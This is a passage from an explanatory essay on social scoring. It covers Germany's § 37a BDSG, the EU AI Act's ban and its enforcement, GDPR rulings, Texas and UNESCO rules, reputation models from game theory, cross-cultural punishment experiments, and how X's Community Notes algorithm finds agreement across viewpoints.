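Lists also lead to disputes about what they cover. Bitkom (2026) wanted parliament to ban only scores that rely exclusively on address data, but parliament kept the full ban. § 37a doesn't define address data, however. SCHUFA's criterion is how long someone has lived at an address, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether that counts as address data. Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), a resolution by Germany's data protection authorities,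 says companies should take the lists into account even when a human makes the final decision.

A vote doesn't guarantee a fair boundary either. Most of the Chinese internet users in Kostka's survey approved of social credit, and a majority anywhere might support linking library fines to housing if few of them expected to be harmed. The other tests are therefore still useful as reasons a legislature should have to give for the boundary it sets. The law could require a scorer to show that its data predict the outcome and to explain the link by something more specific than general carelessness. Loan history meets this requirement easily, because repaying one loan is much like repaying another, but the case for using time at an address is weaker.

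The late library books fail this test, but the case would be harder if the woman had also lost a book and not paid for it, and the library had passed the charge to a debt collector. The landlord would then see an unpaid bill, which does bear on whether she will pay rent. The American time limits would let that entry stay on her record for seven years, even if she paid the next day. Under § 37a, a German credit agency could normally count such a bill only after two written reminders, a warning that it might affect her score, and at least four weeks without her disputing it.

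## How the EU ban and other laws draw the line

Germany's new scoring law lists data that a credit score may not use. The EU AI Act covers scores of every kind and couldn't list the unsuitable data for each, so Article 5(1)(c) sets a general test instead. Regulators and courts must decide in each case whether two areas of life are related and whether a score has fair consequences.

### From public authorities to everyone

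In April 2021, the European Commission proposed to ban AI social scoring that rated people's trustworthiness, but only when it was done by public authorities or on their behalf. That draft would have stopped a city from grading its residents but not a landlords' association from grading tenants. The EU's data protection authorities welcomed the ban in a joint opinion that June, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, and asked lawmakers to extend it to private companies.

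The final text covers both public and private bodies. It also doesn't limit the ban to scores of trustworthiness, so a score for employability or fraud risk can fall under it. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain that scoring by the state is especially serious because people depend on public services, but that private bodies are included because scoring by companies can do similar harm.

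The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the ban has applied since 2 February 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. Each member state decides how far its regulators can fine public bodies, so a city that ran a banned scheme might have to end it without being fined.

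### The elements of the ban

An AI scoring practice is illegal only if it meets all of these conditions:

- Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
- The system evaluates or classifies people, or groups of people, over a period of time.
- It does so on the basis of their social behaviour or personal characteristics.
- The resulting score leads, or could lead, to worse treatment for some of them.
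- That treatment either happens in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

Much of the argument about the ban's reach depends on whether a scoring system counts as AI, which is harder to determine than it looks. The Act defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. A program that only follows rules its designers wrote doesn't qualify.

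The EU ban applies only to scoring that covers a period of time. The European Commission says that a single rating based on one specific situation doesn't count, but it warns scorers against using this condition to get around the ban. In its example, a migration authority watches a refugee camp through cameras and motion sensors and uses the recordings to estimate whether particular migrants will abscond. This meets the condition because the data cover a period of time. By the same reasoning, a single scan of someone's last ten years of social media posts should meet it.

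The terms "social behaviour" and "personal characteristics" are broad and exclude very little. The European Commission interprets behaviour to include volunteering, paying debts and obeying traffic rules, and characteristics to include income, address, health and type of car. The ban generally does not cover scores given to companies, although it may cover a score that combines the conduct of a firm's employees if the score directly affects those employees.

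The ban can apply even when the score is only one cause of the worse treatment. A human official can take the final decision, as long as the AI score was important enough to it. One organisation can produce the score and another can act on it. Treatment can be "unfavourable" without causing any damage. Singling someone out for an extra inspection is enough, even if the inspectors find nothing.

Rewards can also count as unfavourable treatment under the EU ban. The European Commission reasons that preferring some people means treating others less favourably, for instance when a housing office moves some applicants up the queue. An EU city therefore couldn't make a general score lawful just by turning its penalties into discounts, whereas China's rules still let cities use personal scores for rewards. The Commission does allow an online shop to offer faster refunds to customers who buy a lot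 and return little, because the privilege is proportionate and everyone else keeps the standard returns process.

The final condition can be met in either of two ways. One is the use of data from an unrelated context, which can bring a score under the ban even if most of its inputs are relevant. In the European Commission's example, a tax authority may use income and property to choose which returns to inspect, but it breaks the law if it also uses taxpayers' social habits. The other is a disproportionately severe consequence. The Commission describes an agency that scores families to find children at risk, then removes children from parents who have only missed a few doctor's appointments or received traffic fines. Even if those facts had some bearing on a child's welfare, they wouldn't justify taking the child away.

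Walzer's and Nissenbaum's theories are little help in judging proportionality, because a penalty can stay within its own area of life and still be far too harsh. On China's court defaulter list, a tiny debt can bring the same penalties as an enormous one, which shows why a law needs to limit both where a penalty applies and how harsh it is.

If a regulator investigates a scoring system, the European Commission expects its supplier and user to show where the data came from, that the data relate to the decision and that the consequences are proportionate. This helps the people scored, who usually can't see enough of a system to prove that it is unfair.

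### Five systems under the test

The outcome depends on details of design, so each system in this table could move to the other side of the line:

| System | Is it AI? | Is the context related? | Are the consequences proportionate? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's star rating | Usually not | Yes | Usually | Allowed |
| Insurance priced on driving data | Often | Yes | If the price matches the risk | Allowed |
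| Welfare fraud score using a spouse's nationality | If a model learned the pattern | No | Doubtful | Banned |
| Tenant score built from social media | Usually | Seldom | Doubtful | Probably banned |
| Citizen points scheme | Not if officials wrote every rule | No | Often not | Banned if it uses AI, otherwise probably not |

The European Commission treats a driver's average star rating from passengers as a collection of human opinions that needs no AI, and distinguishes it from a prediction about a person. It says the ban could apply if a company combined the ratings with other information and had an AI system analyse the result. Even then, a decision about whether someone can keep driving would be related to the context in which the ratings were collected. A bank that bought the ratings and fed them into a mortgage model would run a greater risk of breaching the ban, because politeness to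 passengers has no obvious bearing on repaying a home loan.

Some car insurers use telematics to set premiums, with a device in the car that records speeding and other risky driving. The European Commission allows this if the increase in premium is proportionate to the risk. This is one of the clearer cases because the data and the decision both concern driving. The Commission's counterexample is a life insurer that obtains a customer's spending records from a bank and uses AI to raise the premium. Both insurers are trying to predict claims, so the difference is where the data came from.

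Proportionality is less clear for careful drivers. Suppose a nurse pays a higher premium because she drives home at 3 a.m. after her shift. The increase may match her accident risk, but the Act measures proportionality against her behaviour and its gravity, and she has done nothing wrong. That wording suits penalties better than predictions of risk. The Commission treats a premium that matches the risk as proportionate, which is sensible, but a court could read the text more strictly.

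**Welfare fraud scores.** A welfare agency may use relevant, lawfully collected data to check whether people are entitled to their benefits. The European Commission says the agency may not use an AI fraud score that relies on a spouse's nationality, which has no apparent connection with fraud. It cites a study of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal alongside this example. Finding a correlation between nationality and fraud wouldn't be enough to answer the objection, and the agency would also have to defend the score under discrimination law. Removing nationality might take the score outside the ban, if all the remaining data were related to fraud and the agency didn't treat a high score as proof.

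**Tenant scores from social media.** *EU AI Act prohibited practices*, an unofficial guide, lists tenant screening that draws on social media among the uses most exposed to the ban. The European Commission's guidelines don't discuss such screening, but their examples support that reading. The Commission objects to a welfare score that uses behaviour on social platforms, and to a government score that lets online activity affect someone's chances of a job. A landlord who rejected an applicant because an AI system gave her a low score for posting about parties would be doing much the same thing.

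A landlord could still have an arguable case for using particular posts. If an applicant boasted online about wrecking his last flat, the post would concern housing, wherever he published it. But a system that reads everything an applicant posts to find such a boast also collects a great deal unrelated to housing. A score based only on past rent payments would be much safer, because the landlord would have little to justify.

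**Citizen points schemes.** One of the European Commission's examples closely resembles the schemes in Meritown and Rongcheng. In it, a municipality uses AI to rate residents' trustworthiness. Residents lose points for volunteering too little, returning library books late, leaving rubbish out on the wrong day and paying local taxes late. The municipality withdraws benefits from those with low scores or watches them more closely. The Commission considers these consequences disproportionate, and the scheme also mixes unrelated areas of life.

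However, Meritown's officials apply written rules, and a computer that adds up the points infers nothing. A European city that copied the scheme exactly would probably not be using an AI system, so the ban would not cover the kind of scheme that inspired it. The ban could apply if the city used AI to supply the records, for example with cameras that identify people who drop litter, because it also covers scores produced with an AI system's assistance. But the AI's contribution would have to be important enough to the final score, and a few points for litter in a scheme with hundreds of rules might not be.

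### Scores that data protection law catches

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data whether or not anyone uses AI. It covers computer records and organised paper files, so the village scorekeeper near Rongcheng, who uses a calculator, would have to follow it if she lived in the EU. An organisation that keeps a score needs a legal basis for using the data, and the purpose limitation rule bars it from collecting data for one purpose and then using them for an incompatible one. The Future of Privacy Forum sees a clear link between that rule and the AI Act's provision on unrelated contexts.

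The GDPR also restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Article 22 allows such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. For years, it was unclear whether Article 22 applied to a credit agency that calculates a score but leaves the loan decision to a bank.

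In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) that calculating a person's credit score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. A woman who had been refused a loan had asked the credit agency SCHUFA for her data and an explanation of her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method but kept the weights secret, arguing that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. On that view, only the bank would have had a duty to explain the score, which it didn't understand.

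This ruling is the reason Germany needed § 37a, which uses the exception for decisions that a law authorises. The ruling also covers some scores that the AI Act doesn't ban. The law firm Arthur Cox points out that a score with a significant effect on someone may meet the GDPR's test, but the AI Act's ban also requires an unrelated context or disproportionate treatment. An ordinary credit score that leads a lender to refuse someone a loan can therefore come under Article 22 without falling under the AI Act's ban.

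In February 2025, the Court ruled in case C-203/22 on what a scorer has to explain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy, and she asked why. The Court held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied to their data. A complex formula isn't enough, because most people couldn't use it. An agency might instead explain how a different income or a shorter list of debts would have changed the result.

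Agencies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. Under the ruling, an agency that makes this claim has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the agency's trade secrets against the customer's interest in an explanation and decides how much the customer may see. A national law can't give trade secrets automatic priority.

Data protection law is weaker than a ban in other ways. Consent or a new law can make many automated decisions legal, and Article 22 doesn't apply when a person makes a real decision after considering the score along with other evidence. It covers some scores that people can't avoid in practice, but only if the decision relies on them heavily enough. A landlord who looks at a tenant score, interviews the applicant and then rejects her may be outside Article 22, though the rules on purpose and legal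 basis still apply. Those rules could be the best defence against a points scheme that uses no AI. A city that used library and traffic records to decide who gets a heating discount would have to show that it was allowed to, and it probably couldn't do so without a law authorising that use.

### Objections to the ban

Critics can fairly call "unrelated" and "unjustified" vague. The European Commission's examples are hard to reconcile. It objects to a labour agency that uses marital status or chronic illness to decide who gets help finding work, but accepts the use of people's behaviour in refugee camps in decisions about resettlement or jobs, as long as the authorities follow migration law. It calls the camp records relevant without explaining why. Obeying a camp's rules seems no more related to most jobs than a chronic illness, which might at least affect what help someone needs.

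Defenders can answer that a rule covering every kind of score has to use general terms, because a list of forbidden combinations would be out of date as soon as someone found a new source of data. General terms also suit a system in which scorers have to justify themselves, since scorers who are unsure what is allowed have a reason to leave out doubtful data. But this works only if they expect a regulator to ask for that justification. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

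The exceptions are also somewhat circular. Under the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, the ban shouldn't affect lawful evaluation for a specific purpose. The European Commission relies on this repeatedly, and treats compliance with laws that specify relevant data as a strong sign that a score is acceptable. A national parliament could then help to legalise a doubtful score by passing a law that classed the score's data as relevant. China's limits on social credit have a similar weakness, but EU countries have less freedom to change the limits. Their laws must comply with EU law, including its protections for privacy and equality, and courts can set aside those that don't.

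The exceptions for the state are wider. The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for national security, defence or military purposes. The European Commission also allows police to score people using behaviour from many contexts if the data are relevant to preventing or investigating crime and the treatment is proportionate. Other rules still apply to the police, including a separate ban in the same article on predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. But the word "solely" leaves room for scores that add one or two facts about the person's conduct to a profile. The ban on social scoring may therefore give political activists, and others with the most to fear from a general score, little protection from the agencies that worry them most.

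#### When a formula is not AI

The objection about simple formulas is the most serious because it doesn't depend on how a court reads a vague word. The Commission's 2021 draft defined AI broadly, with an annex that listed statistical methods as well as machine learning. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin, 2026) describes how lawmakers dropped the annex after critics objected that it would cover much ordinary software. A later compromise classed logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of an outcome such as default, as machine learning. The final definition names no methods and depends on whether the system can infer.

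A small credit scorecard shows how difficult it can be to decide what counts as AI, because its table of points doesn't settle the question. In an example from Poretschkin, applicants gain 5 points for a monthly income of 10,000 or more and lose 4 for one of 3,000 or less. They gain 8 points if they have never been between 30 and 59 days late with a payment, lose 13 if it has happened once, and lose 29 if it has happened more often. Anyone can add up the points by hand. Someone with an income of 2,000 and no late payments gets 4 points, while someone with an income of 12,000 and one late payment gets minus 8.

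The answer depends on how the lender arrived at the points. Poretschkin distinguishes several levels:

| Level | What the data determine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; people write every rule | An expert chooses all the points |
| 1 | The numbers in a fixed formula | Logistic regression |
| 2 | Which of several possible formulas to use | Software chooses which facts about applicants to include |
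| 3 | The structure of the rules | A decision tree |
| 4 | The features themselves, as well as the rules | A deep neural network |

Level 0 is outside the Act's definition, and levels 3 and 4 are clearly inside. The dispute is about levels 1 and 2, where much credit scoring takes place. In separate guidelines on the definition, the Commission appears to exclude logistic regression because it can infer but doesn't go beyond basic data processing. Poretschkin points out that this contradicts the Act's own recital, which treats the capacity to infer as going beyond basic data processing. Poretschkin argues that regulators should examine the whole process that produced a score, because software may have selected the facts and income bands even if the last step was a simple regression.

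If the Commission's apparent reading is right, a scorer could escape the ban by replacing a neural network with a regression or a handwritten table. That might sometimes be an improvement, because people can check a table, as SCHUFA's customers now do, and a spouse's nationality is harder to hide among twelve published criteria. But for someone who loses a flat because of late library books, it makes no difference whether a neural network or a clerk set the penalty. The stronger reply is that the GDPR still applies, though it sets conditions where the AI Act imposes a ban. A law aimed at social scoring itself would define the practice by its data and consequences, regardless of the software used.

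### Enforcement up to December 2026

Sources give different dates for when regulators could start to enforce the ban. The Future of Privacy Forum gives August 2025, while the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) gives 2 August 2026. The dates differ because the Act's chapter on penalties applied from the earlier date, but its chapter on market surveillance, which gives inspectors their powers, applied only from the later one. Between those dates, the ban was binding and the Act provided for fines, but the system for finding violations wasn't fully in place.

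Many countries were also late in naming their regulators. The deadline was 2 August 2025, but by March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 member states (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). National authorities enforce the social scoring ban in most cases, while the Commission's AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose AI models. Someone complaining about a tenant score therefore depends on the authority in their own country. When enforcement began in August, the Commission said that success would depend partly on whether member states gave these authorities enough resources (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*).

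No authority had announced any action under the ban when the Future of Privacy Forum analysed it, and none appears to have done so by early December 2026. Denmark's digital agency has, however, completed its first inspections, as it announced in September in Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026). According to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis*, the agency enforces the social scoring ban along with several others, including those on manipulation and on emotion recognition at work. It inspected the telemarketing industry, among others, which suggests that social scoring wasn't its main concern.

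The lack of cases could mean that the ban has deterred people, that few European organisations ever did what it forbids, or that nobody has looked hard enough. There isn't enough evidence to tell which. In its May 2026 review, the European Commission cited a lack of practical experience with the bans. It examined 3,791 reported AI incidents from January 2024 to May 2025 and found some that existing bans might cover, but its examples were biometric identification and emotion recognition at work. It placed algorithms that flag people on housing benefits for fraud in the "high-risk" category, where the Act allows a system on conditions such as human oversight and proper data management. Whether a welfare score is high-risk or banned depends on what data it uses and what happens to the people it flags.

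The high-risk rules will matter more than the ban for most scores, but in 2026 lawmakers postponed them until December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and until August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). Respondents to a consultation told the European Commission that the list of high-risk uses doesn't clearly cover tenant screening, and that it includes life and health insurance but not motor insurance. A tenant score that narrowly avoided the ban could therefore face few obligations under the AI Act, which makes the question of relatedness decisive for tenants.

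The same 2026 amendments did not change the social scoring ban. They added bans on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent and on those that generate child sexual abuse material. Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

### Texas and UNESCO

Texas has a narrower ban with much of the same wording. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids Texas government bodies to use AI to give people a social score that may lead to worse treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. Unlike the EU ban, it also covers scoring that infringes any right under the US or Texas constitution or under state or federal law. If a score punished people for lawful protest, a Texas official couldn't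 defend it by arguing that the penalty was small and the context related.

In other respects, the Texas law is narrower. It applies only if the government body intends to assign a social score or a similar valuation, whereas the EU ban depends on what the system does. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and must give an offender 60 days to fix the violation before suing. Texas also defines AI by its capacity to infer, so a points scheme with handwritten rules could fall outside its law too.

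The Texas ban could apply to only two of the five systems, the welfare score and the citizen points scheme. Much like the Commission's 2021 proposal, it leaves out private landlords, insurers and ride-hailing companies. The Fair Credit Reporting Act still covers reports on tenants and borrowers, so private scores in Texas are regulated mainly for accuracy and permitted uses. A landlord there could therefore use an accurate score built from unrelated conduct more easily than a landlord in the EU.

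The broadest statement against social scoring is the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which all 193 members of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted in November 2021. It states that nobody should use AI systems for social scoring or mass surveillance. It covers companies as well as governments, and it has no exception for related contexts or proportionate treatment. But it isn't legally binding, and it doesn't define social scoring. China adopted it in the same year that Rongcheng rewrote its rules for grading residents.

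## Who sets the criteria, and whether one standard can be fair across societies

Bans such as the EU's rule out some criteria for a social score but leave open who should choose the rest. A government, a company or the people being rated may choose them, or they may in effect come from a statistical model fitted to past outcomes. Who chooses matters most when a criterion turns out to be wrong, because people suffer until someone with the power to change it does so.

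| Source of the criteria | Who can change them | Who bears the errors |
|---|---|---|
| State officials | The officials or their superiors | Residents |
| A company | The company | Customers it wrongly rejects, and the company when it trusts the wrong people |
| The people rated | Members of the group, by agreement | The same people, especially any minority among them |
| A model trained on past outcomes | Whoever chooses the data and the outcome to predict | People unlike those in the data |

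Officials seldom suffer from their own bad rules. Rongcheng's residents got milder ones only after the central government had stepped in.

A company loses money when it trusts the wrong person, so it has a reason to correct that mistake. It has much less reason to look for good borrowers it wrongly turned away, because the income it lost never appears in its accounts. For *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021) interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who work with marginalised Indian communities. The paper describes popular lending apps that treated phoning one's parents daily, having more than 58 contacts or playing car-racing games as signs of good credit. Interviewees thought Indian users had practically no way to get such decisions corrected.

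When the people being rated set the criteria, they are subject to the rules they choose. *The social leverage effect* cites Elinor Ostrom's work on communities that share a resource and appoint monitors to protect it. A monitor who catches a rule-breaker gains prestige, so monitors also have reputations to maintain. This arrangement works best where people know one another, and a majority can still write rules that favor itself.

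People set a trained model's criteria indirectly, by choosing the records it learns from. A lending model, for example, uses whatever went with repayment in old records. One of Sambasivan's interviewees had found Indian women borrowing in male relatives' names, because they expected credit scoring to be biased against women, and then repaying the loans. A model trained on those loans would attribute the women's reliability to the men.

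### When observers disagree

It would matter less who set the criteria if everyone judged conduct in the same way. They don't, and theorists of indirect reciprocity have found that even small disagreements can do a lot of damage. Any judging rule in their models has to cover what happens when someone meets a person with a bad reputation. Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin (2021), in *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation*, compare four rules. All four approve of helping a good person and disapprove of refusing to, but between them they give every possible answer about bad people:

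| Rule | Helping a bad person | Refusing to help a bad person |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Good | Bad |
| Simple Standing | Good | Good |
| Stern Judging | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad |

Nowak and Sigmund's image score follows the first rule, so people who refuse to help cheats lose points. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa later identified eight rules, known as the "leading eight", that keep cooperation stable. All eight let a person in good standing refuse to help someone in bad standing without penalty. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, have since characterised all the stable rules, but like Ohtsuki and Iwasa they assume that everyone agrees on each person's standing.

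*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) drops that assumption. Each player in its model keeps a private list of who is good, misses some of what happens and occasionally misreads what they see. Suppose Ana misreads something Ben did and decides he is bad. She refuses to help him, as her rule allows. Everyone else still thinks Ben is good, so those who see her refuse judge her bad. Anyone who missed the incident goes on helping Ana, and under Stern Judging that counts against them too. Under some rules, including Stern Judging, a group can split into two camps that approve only of their own members.

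Schmid's (2021) thesis, *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information*, includes this study and gives its results in detail. The main simulations had 50 players, and help gave the recipient five times what the helper gave up. Observers missed one act in ten and misread one in twenty of the rest. Each of the leading eight competed against two simpler strategies, always helping and never helping. Players used four of the eight, including Stern Judging, less than 1% of the time. Only three sustained any cooperation, and even their cooperation rates typically stayed below 70% when the researchers varied the conditions.

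### How a public score repairs this

A public score can restore cooperation by giving everyone the same opinion of each person. *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation* (Kessinger and Plotkin, 2024) models this under the Stern Judging norm, with a public body that assesses people and broadcasts the result.

Suppose again that helping takes 1 unit from the helper and gives 5 to the recipient. When opinions are private, half the population thinks well of any given person, whatever that person does. Someone who helps only people they consider good therefore gains (5 − 1) × 0.5, or 2 units per encounter. Someone who never helps gains more, 5 × 0.5 or 2.5 units, so cooperation collapses.

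Now let a single public assessor make a mistake 5% of the time. Helpers have a good reputation 95% of the time and earn 3.8 units. A person who never helps has one only 9.5% of the time, either by mistake or for refusing someone whom the assessor had wrongly marked as bad, and earns about 0.5. In general, if *u* is the assessor's error rate, *b* the benefit of help and *c* its cost, helping is stable when

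*b*/*c* > 1/(1 − 2*u*).

Here help has to be worth only 1.11 times what the helper gives up. This is a strong argument for public reputations, but if the assessor wrongly marks Ben as bad, everybody refuses to help him, whereas Ana's private mistake lost him the help of only one person.

The players in these models also have an advantage over real people, because they all follow the same rule and disagree only about who has done what. Residents of a real city disagree about the rule itself. Some would think better of a neighbour for hiring a man just out of prison, and others would think worse of her. Whoever runs a single score has to pick one rule, and the official record then contradicts the judgment of residents who hold the other.

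Radzvilavicius and colleagues replaced the single assessor with a board and varied its size and strictness. With the right board, all four rules supported high levels of cooperation, so the models don't establish which rule to pick. Stern Judging and Simple Standing did best with a strict board, which calls someone good only if most or all members agree, while the other two needed a tolerant one. Much of the benefit therefore comes from agreement, whatever the criteria, so officials can't defend their particular criteria by pointing to the cooperation that a shared score brings.

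Radzvilavicius and colleagues found that when nearly everyone follows such a board, a person who relies on private judgment does worse, because others punish refusals to cooperate that look unjustified to them. Kessinger and Plotkin calculate that people would rationally pay a tax of up to the whole gain from cooperation, 3.8 units in the example, to keep the board going. At that maximum, they would be no better off than without it. They also show that the board needs regular audits, since its members could sell good reputations.

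Observers can try other ways to reduce disagreement, such as judging Ana by what she believed about Ben or talking to one another until their opinions converge. Schmid also found that cooperation survives private mistakes much better when players keep a running score for each person and apply a threshold to it, so that one misread act doesn't change someone's reputation from good to bad. A public body could publish what people did and let readers judge, which would settle disputes about facts but not about values. eBay does something close to this when it shows buyers the comments behind a percentage.

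### Where people punish the helpful

When people rate one another, the ratings express the raters' own norms. This seems to avoid the problem of an imposed norm, but how well it works depends on what those norms are. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities, from Boston to Muscat.

Groups of four played a game of ten rounds. In each round everyone received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common project, which paid 0.4 tokens to every member for each token contributed. If all four gave everything, each earned 32 tokens, but any individual earned more by keeping their own 20 and still collecting a share of what the others gave. In one version, players could then see what each of the others had given and pay to punish them. Each token spent cost the target three. Nobody learned who had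 punished them.

Players in every city punished those who gave less than they did, with only slight differences in severity. The cities differed far more in how players treated people who gave as much or more. Players in Boston hardly ever punished them, while players in some cities punished them as severely as freeloaders. Herrmann and colleagues call punishing such people antisocial punishment. In Boston, the option to punish raised average contributions from 9.3 to 18.0 tokens. In Muscat and Athens, which had the most antisocial punishment, contributions barely changed, going from 10.0 to 9.9 tokens in Muscat and from 6.4 to 5.7 in Athens.

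Revenge is the most likely explanation. Players who had just been punished spent more on punishing generous members in the next round, presumably because generous members were the most likely to have punished them. Hiding the punishers' names therefore didn't prevent retaliation, and may have spread it to every generous member of the group.

The study also found more antisocial punishment in countries with a weaker rule of law, and in those where survey respondents were more willing to excuse tax evasion and fare dodging. This evidence is too thin to rank cultures. The players were all students, and *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* cautions that the link between antisocial punishment and low cooperation across societies is only a correlation. A commentary on the study connected its results with democracy, but National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and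 do-gooders* points out that China doesn't fit. Players in Chengdu punished generous members less than players in Bonn or Copenhagen did, and the Chengdu players' contributions were 13.9 tokens with punishment and 8.0 without.

The effect of punishment depends on the task as well as the place. Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, ran a similar game in southern Europe and found the same harm from antisocial punishment. When they changed the rules so that the smallest contribution determined what the whole group got, punishment raised contributions substantially.

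A low peer rating may therefore reflect either bad behavior or a conflict with people who behave badly. A worker who reports colleagues for skipping safety checks could end up with the worst rating on the team. This problem could be worse with ratings than in the experiment, where punishing someone cost money, because a one-star rating is free. An operator can reduce the risk by limiting who may rate whom. eBay lets sellers give buyers only positive ratings, which removes the most obvious way for sellers to retaliate and works in any country.

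### Fairness outside Western countries

A company that scores people in many countries can be unfair to some of them if it uses the same criteria everywhere. Sambasivan and colleagues give several reasons why this can happen in India. One interviewee remarked that a motorbike is a nuisance in Mumbai but marks its owner as the richest person in a village, so a lender can't treat it as the same sign of wealth in both places. Members of the Hijra community, a marginalised intersex and transgender group, may share one home and look fraudulent in a system designed for family households. Many programs are also built as if each phone number belonged to one person, although Indian women often borrow phones.

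These are problems of measurement, and better local data would help with them. Disagreements between societies about what fairness requires are harder to resolve. Sambasivan and colleagues point out that the usual technical definitions of fairness come from American law and philosophy. One of these, equal opportunity, means roughly that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting it whichever group they belong to. India's constitution provides for "reservations", which are quotas for Dalits, Adivasis and other groups, to make up for centuries of subordination. Nearly all the study's interviewees suggested reservations as a way to make algorithms fair. The US Supreme Court, by contrast, has banned various quotas. A score that awarded scholarships could satisfy one of these ideas of fairness and violate the other, and more data would not settle which was right.

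Experiments with children suggest that some of this variation starts early. Sambasivan and colleagues cite a comparison of seven countries in which children in every country came to object to getting less than another child, but objecting to getting more was more common in the West.

Players in all 16 of Herrmann's cities, however, punished freeloaders, and a person who refuses to help someone in good standing gets a bad reputation under all four judging rules. A standard that covers only whether people kept their side of a particular bargain, such as delivering what they sold, could probably be fair in most places. Societies disagree much more about who deserves help, how long to hold a grudge and whether past injustice calls for compensation, and anyone designing a general score of character has to take a position on all of these.

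### How Community Notes looks for agreement

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, lets users write short notes that correct or add context to posts. Other users rate the notes, and X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. According to Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, its makers had polarising topics such as Covid-19 in mind. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) recounts that a simple majority decided at first, but X replaced that rule on 28 February 2022. Meta's *Community Notes* describes a version for Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

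X's method is a form of matrix factorisation, a technique that film services have used to predict what viewers will like. Raters call a note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The model then explains each rating as a sum:

rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here *μ* is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and *i*ᵤ is how generous this rater is. The viewpoints of the rater and the note are *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ. The software works out these viewpoints from who agrees with whom, so nobody labels anyone as left or right. When the rater and the note are on the same side, the product is positive and accounts for part of the rating. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) gives the basic condition for showing a note as *i*ₙ above 0.4 and *f*ₙ between −0.5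 and 0.5.

Suppose 100 equally generous people rate two notes. Eighty have a viewpoint of 1, twenty have a viewpoint of −1, and *μ* is 0.3.

| | Factual note | Partisan note |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating from the 80 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Average rating from the 20 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Average rating from everyone | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Note's viewpoint, *f*ₙ | 0 | 0.5 |
| Note's helpfulness, *i*ₙ | 0.45 | 0.2 |
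| Does X show it? | Yes | No |

The partisan note has the higher average rating, but the model attributes much of its support to the raters' viewpoint. The note's rating is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.0 for the 80 raters and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for the 20, where the last term is the effect of viewpoint. A majority therefore can't get a note shown just by being large.

Recent studies have found weaknesses in X's Community Notes model, which gives each person a single number for viewpoint to avoid reading too much into sparse data. The model can therefore recognise only one line of division. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) examines a second one among X's raters. A note could appeal to both the left and the right while everyone from a particular country objects to it. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) used 200 numbers per person to describe 406,181 raters, which suggests how much detail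 one number may leave out.

Before calculating the final result, X also removes raters whose ratings keep diverging from the outcome. This filters out careless raters and some malicious ones, but it can also exclude a minority that is consistently right. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* tested the published code on simulated ratings, including some from a minority who deliberately marked down helpful notes, and concluded that such raters can still distort the result. *Gaming Consensus* (2026), which studies coordinated manipulation, lists defences that X has added, such as detecting groups who rate the same notes together.

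### From rating notes to rating people

The method is attractive for rating people because it discounts one-sided hostility. If passengers from one group marked down drivers from another while everyone else rated those drivers normally, the model could attribute some of the low ratings to the passengers' viewpoint. A campaign of one-star ratings from a single political camp would also count for less than in a plain average.

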